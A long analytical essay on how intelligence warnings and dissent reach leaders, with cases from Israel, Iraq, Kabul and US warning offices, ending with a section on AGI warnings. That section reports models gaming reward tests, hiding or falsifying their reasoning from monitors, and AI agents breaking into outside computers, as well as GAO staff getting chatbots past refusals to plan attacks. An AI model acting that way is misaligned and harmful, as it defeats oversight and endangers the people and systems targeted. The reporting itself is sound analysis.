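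Only preliminary findings from Numa's committee have appeared in the press. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*, citing the Israeli broadcaster Kan, says that reports of a plan to break through the Gaza Division's defences had been arriving since 2016 and 2017. The belief that Hamas was deterred lasted through three chiefs of staff, and the investigators blame how the information was interpreted, not a lack of it.

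On 5 October 2026 Oren Solomon, a former head of one of the army's investigation teams, complained that the findings were still secret after ten months. Srugim's *הבכיר הביטחוני מטיל פצצה* quotes him accusing the army of withholding them because they might embarrass Zamir, a former head of Southern Command, and Gadi Eisenkot, who was chief of staff when the first version of the plan arrived and was running for election when Solomon spoke. Solomon offered no proof of this motive.

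These military inquiries do not cover the politicians. Ynet reports that Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, learned of the plan in 2018, but no published inquiry has tested this. After the election of 27 October 2026, the new parliament voted 65 to 50 in a preliminary reading for a state commission of inquiry with broad powers (Arab News, *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu*). On 4 December Netanyahu, who had long opposed such a commission, offered to accept one if both sides agreed on the judge who would lead it (i24NEWS, *Eisenkot aims to form government next week as Netanyahu offers state inquiry*, 2026).

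### Comparing the two warnings

| | Ukraine | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| What the warning specified | The attacker, the scale and the season | The attacker, the targets and the method, but no date |
| Who believed it | The American president, Britain and the Baltic states | A few junior analysts |
| Who doubted it | Kyiv, Paris, Berlin and most other allies | Most of the senior officers who read it |
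| Quiet precedent | The build-up of April 2021 | The SIM cards of the year before |
| Why the enemy seemed deterred | The war would cost Russia too much | Israel's reply would ruin Hamas |

In both cases, the detailed intelligence showed what the enemy could do but not whether he would do it. Even a more complete copy of Jericho Wall would not have shown whether Sinwar meant to use it. The most useful details were of actions that a bluffing or merely cautious enemy would be unlikely to take, such as Russia's spending on reserves or repeated rehearsals of one particular plan. Dahl's finding that prevention needs precise warning and receptive leaders fits Israel well. The United States had precise warning and receptive leaders but still could not prevent the invasion of Ukraine, because it was unwilling to fight Russia and its threats of sanctions did not deter Putin.

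People of higher rank could do more about a warning they believed. Biden could declassify the intelligence and send the CIA's director to Moscow, while Vav could do little more than send an email. But Biden's rank did not convince the allies, who trusted their own intelligence services more. American officials could also believe the warning about Ukraine without admitting that their own defences had failed, whereas an Israeli general who believed Vav would have had to conclude that years of policy towards Gaza were mistaken.

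Earlier signs that led to no attack were weak grounds for reassurance, because an enemy who prepares and then postpones leaves the same signs as one who never meant to attack. Ynet reports that Hamas came close to carrying out its plan around the spring holidays of both 2022 and 2023, and that neither the army nor the Shin Bet noticed. The calm that reassured some officers was therefore partly the result of Hamas postponing its attack.

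The assumption of deterrence was reasonable in both cases, and therefore hard to shake. Raad Saad, the Hamas commander who turned the plan into detailed operations, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza and bring down Hamas. Sinwar and the movement's military chief, Mohammed Deif, removed him from his post. Israeli analysts who thought an attack would be ruinous for Hamas thus agreed with one of its senior planners, but they wrongly assumed that its leaders would accept the same argument. To catch this mistake, an army has to ask both whether the enemy would be foolish to attack and what it would expect to see if the enemy had decided to attack anyway. In September 2023, those signs included fighters rehearsing the capture of Israeli towns.

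## Do devices for bringing dissent to leaders work?

Israel already had a unit whose job was to question the view that Hamas would not attack. After the Agranat Commission reported on the failure of 1973, Israeli military intelligence created a Department of Control to check and contradict the work of its other branches. According to Al Majalla, Israelis often call it Ifcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning that the opposite turned out to be true.

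Other governments have tried similar devices. Some assign people to argue against the prevailing view, as Israel does. Others let officials who sincerely disagree put their views on record, and promise not to punish them for it. A few have kept a permanent office to look for dangers that others are too busy to notice.

### Israel's devil's advocates in 2023

The head of the Israeli unit warned four times in September 2023 that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, a Times of Israel summary of a report by Israel's Channel 12. His notes of 21 and 26 September went to decision-makers throughout the army and the government, and he repeated the warning at an annual assessment meeting on the 26th and in front of the head of military intelligence on the 27th. He thought Hamas had a reason to act because the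 Palestinian Authority, its rival, was recovering and Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia.

This account comes from a letter he wrote that December, after the attack, but investigators can easily check it because the notes were dated and had many readers. As reported, he predicted a confrontation but did not describe a mass invasion, so a general who believed him might have prepared for rockets instead. He argued from Hamas's motives, while Vav's email of the same month dealt with its capabilities. A reader with both would have had a much stronger case for concern.

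The unit reached the right people, but they still believed that Hamas was deterred, possibly because they expected the unit to disagree. Suppose that a reassuring estimate is wrong 2% of the time. If a unit objects to every such estimate, the chance that the estimate is wrong is still 2% after it objects. Suppose that an ordinary analyst instead objects to 60% of the wrong estimates and only 5% of the right ones. When she objects, the chance that the estimate is wrong rises to about 20%. A unit ordered to object can therefore be persuasive only if it also tells its readers which objections it believes.

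Israel had also adopted a more mechanical safeguard after 1973. Analysts used a checklist of signs of preparation for war to estimate its probability, whatever they thought the enemy intended. Nobody could dismiss such a list as one officer's contrarian opinion. However, National Institute for Public Policy (2024), which describes this "warning model", says that the practice had eroded by 2023.

Hamas's surprise attack in 2023 revived the debate over who should warn Israel's government. The Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (2025) discusses how far Israel will go in reforming its warning system. Shapira blames both military intelligence and the army's senior commanders for not noticing that their assumptions about Hamas were out of date. This suggests that a better review unit would solve only part of the problem.

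### The Team B exercise of 1976

The United States tried assigned opposition on a larger scale during the Cold War. Members of the president's board of outside intelligence advisers thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, let outside experts write rival assessments from the same secret evidence. The CIA's analysts were called Team A and the outsiders Team B. Two Team B panels studied Soviet air defences and missile accuracy. A third, led by Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, studied Soviet aims.

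Pipes's panel argued that CIA analysts wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. This was reasonable to check, since Israeli analysts had made a similar mistake about Sadat. But the panel then made its own errors, all of which overstated the Soviet threat. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the real number was less than half that. When it found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new way of detecting submarines, it suggested that the system might exist in secret, which no amount of searching could have disproved.

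Team B's membership explains much of this. Its panel on Soviet aims consisted of people who already took a dark view of the Soviet Union, and the Senate's intelligence committee complained in 1978 that it had represented only one side of the debate. News of the panel's conclusions leaked within weeks, and campaigners for higher military spending used them. The CIA's own forecasts of Soviet forces from those years turned out too high, and Team B was pushing them even higher.

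Pipes and his colleagues replied that an agency doesn't notice its assumptions until someone who disagrees with them reads the evidence. They may have been right, but a better test would have included another panel that thought the CIA too pessimistic, so that Bush could see how far the same evidence could support either view.

### The Red Cell and the law of 2004

Within days of the September 2001 attacks, CIA director George Tenet set up a small group called the Red Cell and told it to think unconventionally. Its analysts write short speculative papers on questions that regular offices don't ask. One that WikiLeaks published in 2010 considered what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. The CIA says little about who reads the papers or what they have changed, so outsiders cannot judge whether the Red Cell works or how active it was in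 December 2026.

A one-time exercise at another agency is better documented. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, the National Counterterrorism Center asked a few analysts who had not worked on the case to review the evidence that he was living in a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates of the probability ranged from about 40% to 75%, while the CIA's lead analyst was about 95% sure. President Barack Obama treated the odds as about even and ordered the raid anyway. The review gave him a better idea of the risk he was taking but did not change the decision.

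Congress made alternative analysis a legal duty in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which also created the post of director of national intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities* (2011) calls the act the most comprehensive reform of American intelligence in more than 50 years. The director must assign someone to ensure that agencies carry out alternative analysis, and must name a person to whom analysts can bring complaints of bias or political pressure.

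The analytic ombudsman has had at least one visible effect. In January 2021 Barry Zulauf, then the ombudsman, told Congress that analysis of foreign interference in the 2020 election had lost objectivity in both directions. He found that officials had altered some reporting on Russia, and that some China analysts had held back because they disliked the Trump administration's policies. His findings came after the election, too late to affect how people understood the campaign.

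The duty to consider alternatives is written into law, but the evidence that it works is limited. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested one popular method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists several explanations and scores each piece of evidence against all of them. In an experiment published in 2019, they randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work on a problem with a known answer, either with or without the method. Those who had learned the method skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced their bias was mixed, and the method may have made their judgements less consistent.

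### Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

Psychologists and management scholars have tested devil's advocacy more often. In 1990 Charles Schwenk pooled the results of earlier experiments, mostly from laboratories. In a typical experiment, some participants received an expert's recommendation about a business problem, others also received a critique of it, and a third group received a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. Schwenk found that people who received the critique made better decisions on average than those who received only the recommendation. The evidence for adding a rival plan was weaker.

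This supports giving leaders a critique, but the study compared this with relying on one expert whom nobody questioned. Governments usually have several agencies that already argue with one another, so an extra critic may add less. The participants also had no careers at stake and no loyalty to the recommendation.

In a study published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. Small groups discussed a problem while one member defended a minority opinion. In some groups the dissenter sincerely held that opinion. In others the group knew that the dissenter was playing devil's advocate, and the experimenters varied what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent led the other members to produce more and better solutions than any version of the role,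 including the one in which the advocate believed what she was arguing.

A related experiment by Nemeth's group suggests a reason. People who had listened to a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in support of their original position. Similarly, in a 2002 study by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, employees and managers made an investment decision in groups of three. Groups whose members had really disagreed beforehand looked for information on both sides more evenly than groups that used a devil's advocate, although the advocate helped a little.

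These findings are compatible with Schwenk's. An assigned critic seems to be better than no critic, and a sincere one better still. But Nemeth mainly measured the number and quality of people's ideas, which is only part of deciding well. Also, a sincere dissenter in a laboratory doesn't have to work with the same colleagues for years afterward.

Leaders can also turn a sincere dissenter into an assigned one. *The State Department Dissent Channel* (Berndt and Holzer, 2023) notes that everybody in the department knew that George Ball, its second-ranking official, opposed escalating the war in Vietnam. James Thomson, who worked in the White House at the time, later wrote that Ball's colleagues encouraged him to act as the resident devil's advocate. This let them feel that they had heard the other side and let Ball feel that he had done his duty. Judging by Nemeth's evidence, treating his opinion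 as a role probably made it easier to resist.

### The State Department bureau that doubted the Iraq estimate

An agency that disagrees with a National Intelligence Estimate can record its dissent in the text. In a well-known example, the October 2002 estimate on Iraq, most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, a small office with no spies of its own, wrote that Iraq's activities did not add up to a compelling case for that conclusion. It also doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for enriching uranium, and called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa highly dubious.

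Experts at the Department of Energy, which builds American centrifuges, agreed with the bureau about the tubes. Air Force intelligence dissented from the judgment that Iraq was developing small drones mainly to spray chemical or biological agents. The dissenters were right each time. The Energy Department and the Air Force also knew the most about the equipment in question, so a reader could have given their footnotes extra weight without knowing the outcome. That rule would not have favoured the State Department's bureau, which had no special expertise in centrifuges and agreed with the other agencies that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

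Few of the people deciding on the war closely read the State Department intelligence bureau's dissent in the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programs. The CIA left the bureau's position out of the public version. Press reports later said that no more than a handful of senators had read the full classified text before voting on the war, and a White House official admitted in 2003 that Bush and Rice had not read its footnotes.

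The bureau had more effect on a smaller decision. In early 2003 its analysts reviewed a draft of the speech that Secretary of State Colin Powell was to give to the United Nations, and marked 38 claims as weak or unsupported. His staff removed or corrected 28 of them. Powell kept the claim about the tubes but told his audience that experts disagreed about it. The dissenters worked for Powell, and they attached each objection to a specific claim he could remove.

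One dissenting footnote that proved right does not show that such footnotes are usually right. Press accounts also credit the bureau with expecting stronger Ukrainian resistance in 2022 than other agencies did, but journalists look for the bureau's successes. To know how much a new dissent should worry a president, someone would have to score every dissent in decades of estimates, including the forgotten ones.

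The system still records dissents, as a memo of April 2025 shows. The National Intelligence Council judged that Venezuela's government probably was not directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. President Trump had claimed that it was when he invoked a wartime law to deport alleged members. The FBI partly dissented, saying that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members to migrate. In May Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair and his deputy. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence, but critics thought the two had lost their jobs over an unwelcome finding. If the critics are right, the main judgment was riskier to write than the dissent.

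### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department has had a dissent procedure for American diplomats since 1971. It set up the procedure after many younger officers had opposed the Vietnam War and felt that nobody would listen. Any American employee can send a message on a substantive policy question. The rules in the department's *Dissent Channel* (1998) promise "serious, high-level review and response" and bar reprisals. The department's Policy Planning Staff normally writes the reply.

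The first message came from Dacca, now the capital of Bangladesh, where Pakistan's army had begun killing Bengalis in March 1971. The consul general, Archer Blood, wanted Washington to condemn the killings. As The Foreign Service Journal (2017) explains, he did not know that Kissinger was using Pakistan as his go-between for the secret opening to China. So although Blood and his colleagues were right about the massacre, they could not answer Kissinger's real reason for staying silent. The White House had Blood recalled. Its leaders had heard him clearly, so the case counts against the view that better channels would solve the problem.

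People who know the channel disagree about its value. A historical article in the Foreign Service Journal (2011) argued that it had done little to affect foreign policy in 40 years, and that this reflected its success at quelling dissent inside the department. On that view, an officer who might have resigned or spoken to a reporter instead writes a classified cable, receives a polite reply and goes back to work. Use was also low for long periods. *On Dissent and Disloyalty* (Kashkett, 2005) reported that use had fallen to very little since the 1970s, although the United States was fighting two disputed wars in 2005.

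The Foreign Service Journal (2023) claims that recent dissents sent through the State Department's Dissent Channel led to new policies and changes to existing ones. Those messages are still classified, so outsiders can't check this. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said he read and answered every dissent (The Foreign Service Journal, 2023).

Dissenters are also not always right. In 2016, 51 diplomats used the State Department's Dissent Channel to urge military strikes against the Syrian government. The Obama administration did not take their advice, and people still disagree about whether it should have. Counting the dissents that changed policy would therefore not measure how well the channel works, because some deserved to be rejected.

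### The cable from Kabul in July 2021

On 13 July 2021, as American troops were leaving Afghanistan, staff at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Taliban were advancing fast and that the Afghan army might collapse. They asked for a faster evacuation. The Washington Times (2021), repeating the first press report, says that 23 of them signed the warning. Kabul fell 33 days later. During the rushed evacuation that followed, a suicide bomber outside the airport killed 13 American servicemembers and more than 150 Afghans.

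The warning was specific, came from people on the spot, and reached the secretary of state through the channel. Jonathan Finer, the deputy national security adviser, responded that nobody had predicted a collapse within days, and a State Department spokesman said officials had used the cable in their planning, according to Dawn's *US diplomats sent cable in mid-July warning of potential swift Taliban takeover*. Finer addressed only the timing, but the staff had asked for a faster evacuation, which would have helped whether Kabul fell in August or November.

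The administration had a better argument. Biden said that Afghanistan's leaders had asked him not to organise a mass departure, because it would destroy confidence in their government. A large evacuation in July might have brought the collapse forward. But officials could have begun collecting names, processing visa papers and planning for more aircraft with less publicity than an evacuation, and this would have made the August airlift less chaotic. The State Department started flying out Afghan interpreters at the end of July, so the question is how much more it could have done in a month.

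The evidence on this question is incomplete. Dawn reports that the State Department released only 24 pages of its 85-page review of the evacuation from Afghanistan. In those pages, the reviewers found that senior officials in both the Trump and Biden administrations had given too little thought to the worst case. The Afghanistan War Commission, an independent body that Congress created, expects to publish its final report in August 2027.

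The cable also raised the question of who may read a dissent. Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, demanded to see it, and Blinken eventually let him and the committee's senior Democrat read it. In the committee's *Chairman McCaul Reads Afghanistan Dissent Channel Cable and State Response*, McCaul called the access unprecedented. The department feared that officers would write less frankly if they expected politicians to read their messages. McCaul cited three former ambassadors who disagreed. One, Thomas Boyatt, had written a dissent over Cyprus in 1974 that Kissinger refused to give to Congress.

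If no outsider ever reads the dissents, a secretary can ignore them without consequence. But if Congress reads them, each dissent may be used against the administration, and the department's loyal staff will be slower to sign. The investigation of the Afghanistan withdrawal quickly turned partisan. Republicans used it against Biden, while House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats replied that Trump had started a withdrawal that only a large new deployment could have reversed. Congress could reduce the conflict by reading the messages after a fixed delay, or by receiving yearly counts of dissents and replies.

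### What whistleblower law protects

Intelligence staff can report wrongdoing by a separate route. Under a 1998 law, they can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. A 2012 presidential directive and a 2014 law added bans on reprisals.

The best-known case came in August 2019, when an intelligence officer complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it, and released it in September only after the committees protested. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020. The complaint reached Congress, but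 the procedure is fragile because it depends on an inspector general whom the president can remove.

The law would not have helped most of the people in earlier sections who gave warnings. Its definition of an urgent concern covers abuses, violations of law and serious deficiencies, but excludes differences of opinion about policy. An analyst who thinks her agency is underrating an enemy has not discovered wrongdoing, so her protection depends on her managers or an ombudsman. She would be in a stronger position if she found that somebody had suppressed the intelligence.

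People who support the leadership can also use whistleblower status. In May 2026 James Erdman told a Senate committee that he was speaking as a whistleblower and in support of the administration's order to end the "weaponization" of the intelligence agencies. *Written Testimony of James E. Erdman III* (Erdman, 2026) describes a task force that Gabbard had set up in April 2025 to restore transparency. Such whistleblowers may be telling the truth about past abuses. But leaders need little courage to welcome criticism of their predecessors, so a government's welcome for these whistleblowers is weak evidence of how it would treat those who criticize its current leaders.

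### Offices whose only task is to warn

From the late 1970s until 2011 the National Intelligence Council included a national intelligence officer for warning. Charles Allen held the post in 1990, when Iraq massed troops near Kuwait. On 25 July he put the chance of military action above 60%, and on 1 August he warned that an attack was imminent. Iraq invaded the next day. Many officials had believed the Arab leaders who assured them that Saddam Hussein was bluffing. Clarke and Eddy's chapter on Kuwait later presented Allen as an expert whose accurate warning was ignored.

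Allen had a clear mandate and direct access to senior officials, but he still had to persuade them, and some colleagues thought he raised alarms too readily. An officer whose only task is to warn invites this suspicion, as does a unit ordered to disagree. If the officer rarely warns, people question whether the job is needed.

James Clapper, who became director of national intelligence in 2010, abolished the warning officer's post in 2011 while shrinking his office. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Office of Director of National Intelligence to be Downsized*, he cut functions that were neither required by law nor part of his core mission. He also appointed a manager for every region and subject to coordinate the agencies' work, according to *Change and Continuity*, an account on the CIA's website. A manager for Iran will presumably watch for a war with Iran. But no manager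 covers a danger that belongs to no existing subject, the kind a warning officer was best placed to notice.

Supporters of the change say that warning is every analyst's duty and that a special office lets the others forget it. Proctor argues that this is not enough, because analysts usually look for the most likely outcome and defend an agreed line, while warning requires attention to what is merely possible. He divides the work into exploring for new threats, tracking known ones, supporting leaders during a crisis and making sure the warning reaches people who can act. An agency could spread the first three among its analysts and still need somebody to do the last. In his review of the Norwegian casebook described earlier, Proctor notes that several chapters recommend separate warning papers because readers miss warnings inside routine reports. The Pentagon's joint staff still had a warning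 staff in June 2025, when Proctor worked there.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies asked the IMF and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to run a joint early warning exercise. Twice a year since 2009, their staff have identified unlikely but very damaging risks and presented them, with possible responses, to finance ministers and central bank governors in a closed session. The exercise answers several complaints about the IMF's conduct before the crisis. It covers rich countries, it is supposed to concentrate on improbable events, and its audience can act on the warnings.

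Ministers keep the list secret to avoid frightening markets, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has been right or whether anybody has responded. Identifying a risk is also easier than making somebody fix it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, American supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. They had seen many of the weaknesses but had not forced the bank to fix them in time.

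Clarke and Eddy proposed the most ambitious office, which Clarke describes in the Penn Gazette as a National Warning Office in the Executive Office of the President. It would have a deliberately vague mandate to look across all departments for disasters that no part of government is dealing with, and would ignore continuing problems such as obesity. It would also help agencies encourage dissent from qualified experts, and would train a small group of people from every cabinet department to share early signs of danger. Clarke's model is the Epidemic Intelligence Service, whose "disease detectives" look for new outbreaks.

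No president has created the office. It would handle dangers that are nobody's responsibility, and its closeness to the president would give it status. But that closeness is a weakness too, since a new president could quickly abolish the office or fill it with people who share his worries. Its staff would also need a way to choose among thousands of warners, and the Cassandra checklist has not been shown to provide one.

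### What Washington cut or changed in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has reorganised much of the system through which American warnings and dissents travel.

| Device or body | What happened |
|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council | Gabbard dismissed its two leaders in May 2025. That August she abolished its Strategic Futures Group, which wrote long-range forecasts and had warned of pandemics. |
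| Office of the director of national intelligence | Gabbard announced in August 2025 that she would cut its staff by nearly half. The alternative-analysis duties of 2004 are statutory, so only Congress can remove them. |
| CIA analysis | The agency withdrew several past reports in February 2026, calling them biased. |
| Dissent Channel | Rules of January 2026 still recognise it. |
| Whistleblower law | The 1998 procedure remains, with the later bans on reprisals. |
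| National intelligence officer for warning | Nobody has restored the post. |
| National Warning Office | It remains a proposal. |

Other bodies lost staff or faced cuts. Government Executive's *ODNI expected to shrink counterintelligence, counterterror centers* (2025) described a plan to shrink or close two centres that coordinate work against spies and terrorists. According to Just Security, the director's office crippled the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, although the law did not allow its formal closure until 2028. The administration's supporters made a serious argument that the director's office had grown too large and duplicated the agencies' work. Clapper had made a similar argument in 2011.

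According to the CIA, its director, John Ratcliffe, said the withdrawn reports fell short of the agency's standards of impartiality. They included a 2021 paper on women's part in violent white extremism. The Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Tom Cotton, welcomed the withdrawal, saying such reports contained no intelligence, while the committee's senior Democrat, Mark Warner, called it part of a pattern of sidelining career experts (CNN 2026). Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, defended the extremism paper as strong analysis. Even if Ratcliffe was right about every report, analysts now know that a later director may publicly disown their work, and some may choose safer subjects.

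The Dissent Channel still exists under State Department (2026) rules, which exempt its messages from the review that other communications about the department's business must pass. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), ten officers used it in 2025 to oppose the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and later won an award from the diplomats' association for doing so. The department dismantled the agency despite their objections.

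The rules around the dissent channel have become less reassuring. After the Environmental Protection Agency suspended employees who had signed a letter of dissent, the Foreign Service Journal (2025) expressed concern that the channel's legal protection might be next. In April 2025 the State Department (2025) marked the section of its manual on the Policy Planning Staff, which answers dissents, as under review. By autumn 2026 the diplomats' association had counted 43 substantive changes to the department's personnel rules, all made without consulting it. One of them, according to the Foreign Service Journal's *FAM Changes* (2026), dropped the principle that similar offences should bring similar penalties, which matters to an officer deciding whether to sign a dissent.

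She also has fewer senior colleagues to consult. Hansler's *As global crises multiply, scores of US diplomats say they have been* (2026) reports that the department finished dismissing nearly 250 diplomats in May 2026, on top of more than 1,000 civil servants. The department denies that it has been hollowed out and says it now responds faster. The American Foreign Service Association's *Trust is Gone* (2026) estimates that the senior diplomatic service shrank by about 40% between January 2025 and October 2026. Some of the 1,061 members who answered its survey said that reports from abroad had to match Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. The association is a party to the dispute, and unhappy members were probably more likely to answer. But if embassies do withhold unwelcome news, no device in Washington can pass it on to leaders.

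### How the devices fail, and whether having none would be worse

These devices often become rituals. A leader who has received the devil's advocate's memo or answered the cable can say he considered the alternative, whether or not he did. The best check is to ask what he did differently, for example whether he ordered a search for evidence that would settle the disagreement. The false message from Midway about fresh water was a real test, because the people who planned it did not know what response it would get.

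Low rank also often weakens dissent, as Vav and the border observers found in 2023. But high rank is not enough to make leaders listen. Allen failed in 1990 despite his seniority, as did Ball, who had rank, access and sincerity.

A political faction can also take control of such a device. The people who chose Team B wanted a particular answer and got it. This is hard to prevent because the person who appoints the critics usually has opinions about what they should criticise. An agency that chooses its own critics, on the other hand, may pick gentle ones. A director could try to avoid both problems by letting rival agencies each name some of the members.

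Sceptics say the devices are worse than useless because they give leaders a false sense of having heard everything. Betts thought little of most reforms but did not go that far. Without a formal device, dissent reaches leaders only if the dissenter has a powerful friend, a willing newspaper or a readiness to resign. The IMF staff who kept quiet before 2008 because strong views could ruin a career had little formal protection, and their silence did more harm than an empty procedure for hearing dissent would have done.

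The devices are also cheap. If a review unit costs $4 million a year and the surprise it might prevent would cost $10 billion, the unit pays for itself by lowering the yearly chance of that surprise by 0.04 percentage points. No study could detect so small an effect from the few surprises a country suffers, so the failure in 2023 does not show that Israel's unit was a waste of money. The calculation does not show that the unit works either, because it could be used to justify any office that costs so little.

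Even a dissent that a leader rejects leaves a dated record of what the staff believed before anyone knew the outcome, which is why historians find the Kabul cable and the Iraq footnote useful. A government that kept all such records could eventually learn whose dissents to trust. Few have tried, because secrecy makes it difficult and officials have little wish to track their own mistakes.

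## Warnings about artificial general intelligence and what governments have done with them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Many warnings also concern superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The disasters these warnings describe have not happened, so nobody can yet tell which warnings are accurate.

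The warnings describe four harms: humans losing control of AI systems, criminals or hostile states using them for cyberattacks and weapons, AI upsetting the balance between armed forces, and AI putting millions out of work. The same person often warns of several of these, but an official could believe that AI will eliminate many jobs without believing that it will escape human control.

### Warnings that people will lose control

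On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a Senate subcommittee that AI could go "quite wrong" and suggested a federal agency to license the most powerful models. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Altman signed it, as did Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI. The statement contained no date, probability or specific proposal.

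Later warnings included odds and dates, which vary widely. Senator Bernie Sanders collected several of them in a statement of 2 December 2026, which NDTV Profit reprinted. Hinton puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades at 10% to 20%. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said that if AI keeps to its fastest path, an AI takeover would be about as likely as not, with a meaningful risk of one in the next six to twelve months. His estimate is for that path only, not for the overall chance of a takeover.

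In July 2026, more than 1,000 scientists at leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning of a real risk that AI would improve so fast that people could no longer understand or control it.

The warning that had the most effect on Congress came from Jacob Coxon, a junior employee who had left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares. On 8 September he wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone before 2030. According to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, several Anthropic employees backed him publicly, including Samuel Marks, who said that human extinction could happen in the next few years. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action.

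Amodei published an essay the same month, asking the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on development, which Altman promoted.

More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026) that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Mills reported this on 24 November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

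Their worry comes partly from how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of doing a task and receives a reward when it passes a test. A more capable model is also better at passing the test without doing the task properly, and may get around safety rules if that raises its score. Researchers have caught some of this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. But according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models show less of their reasoning, and some have hidden it or written a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

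Mills's sources were anonymous, and she gives no figure for how many employees share their fears. In the replies she quotes, neither company denied that staff had these fears. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment (getting a system to behave as people intend). He said no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei still thought that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but he called for a law that would block companies from training or releasing models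 above certain capability levels unless their safety and security had improved to match.

In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders called AI a national emergency. He relied mostly on quotations from scientists and executives, and said he was not an expert. He overstated one point, saying Anthropic had delayed its model because it feared the model would escape human control.

### The incidents of summer 2026

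Between July and September, four companies disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In July OpenAI said that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its systems had entered three organisations' computers. Meta disclosed one such case in August. In September Google disclosed three cases from May, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Most of these details come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

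Some later reports involve governments. Sanders cited the Australian prime minister's announcement that an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, had broken into the country's healthcare system. The research laboratory Transluce described attempts on a Canadian government website but said it could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. MeriTalk (2026), citing *The New York Times*, notes that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing.

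These incidents are evidence that AI systems can take harmful actions their developers did not authorise, and that developers may not notice for weeks or months. They are weaker evidence of an extinction risk, since people discovered the intrusions and could still respond. At the end of September OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

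### Warnings of cyberattacks and weapons

Officials can check these warnings more easily than warnings about losing control, because they can measure how well existing systems perform. Jen Easterly, who led the federal cybersecurity agency until January 2025, wrote in June 2026 that attackers were exploiting newly discovered software flaws faster and faster. In *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I*, Easterly (2026) noted Anthropic's claim that one of its models had found thousands of unknown flaws in important software. She thought such models could help defenders repair software but would help attackers just as much in the wrong hands.

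The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the danger of misuse in spring 2026. Its staff asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, without telling the companies that run them, for help with attacks that would kill many people or damage the electricity grid. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, all four at first refused, removed information or suspended accounts. The staff got round these safeguards and obtained feasible plans from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. The information was not new, but GAO thought the chatbots had done in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months.

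GAO ran only one test on each chatbot. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that this was too few to draw statistical conclusions or rank the companies. GAO's staff also drew on outside sources and their own experience, so a novice might have done less well. OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT had refused many of the requests.

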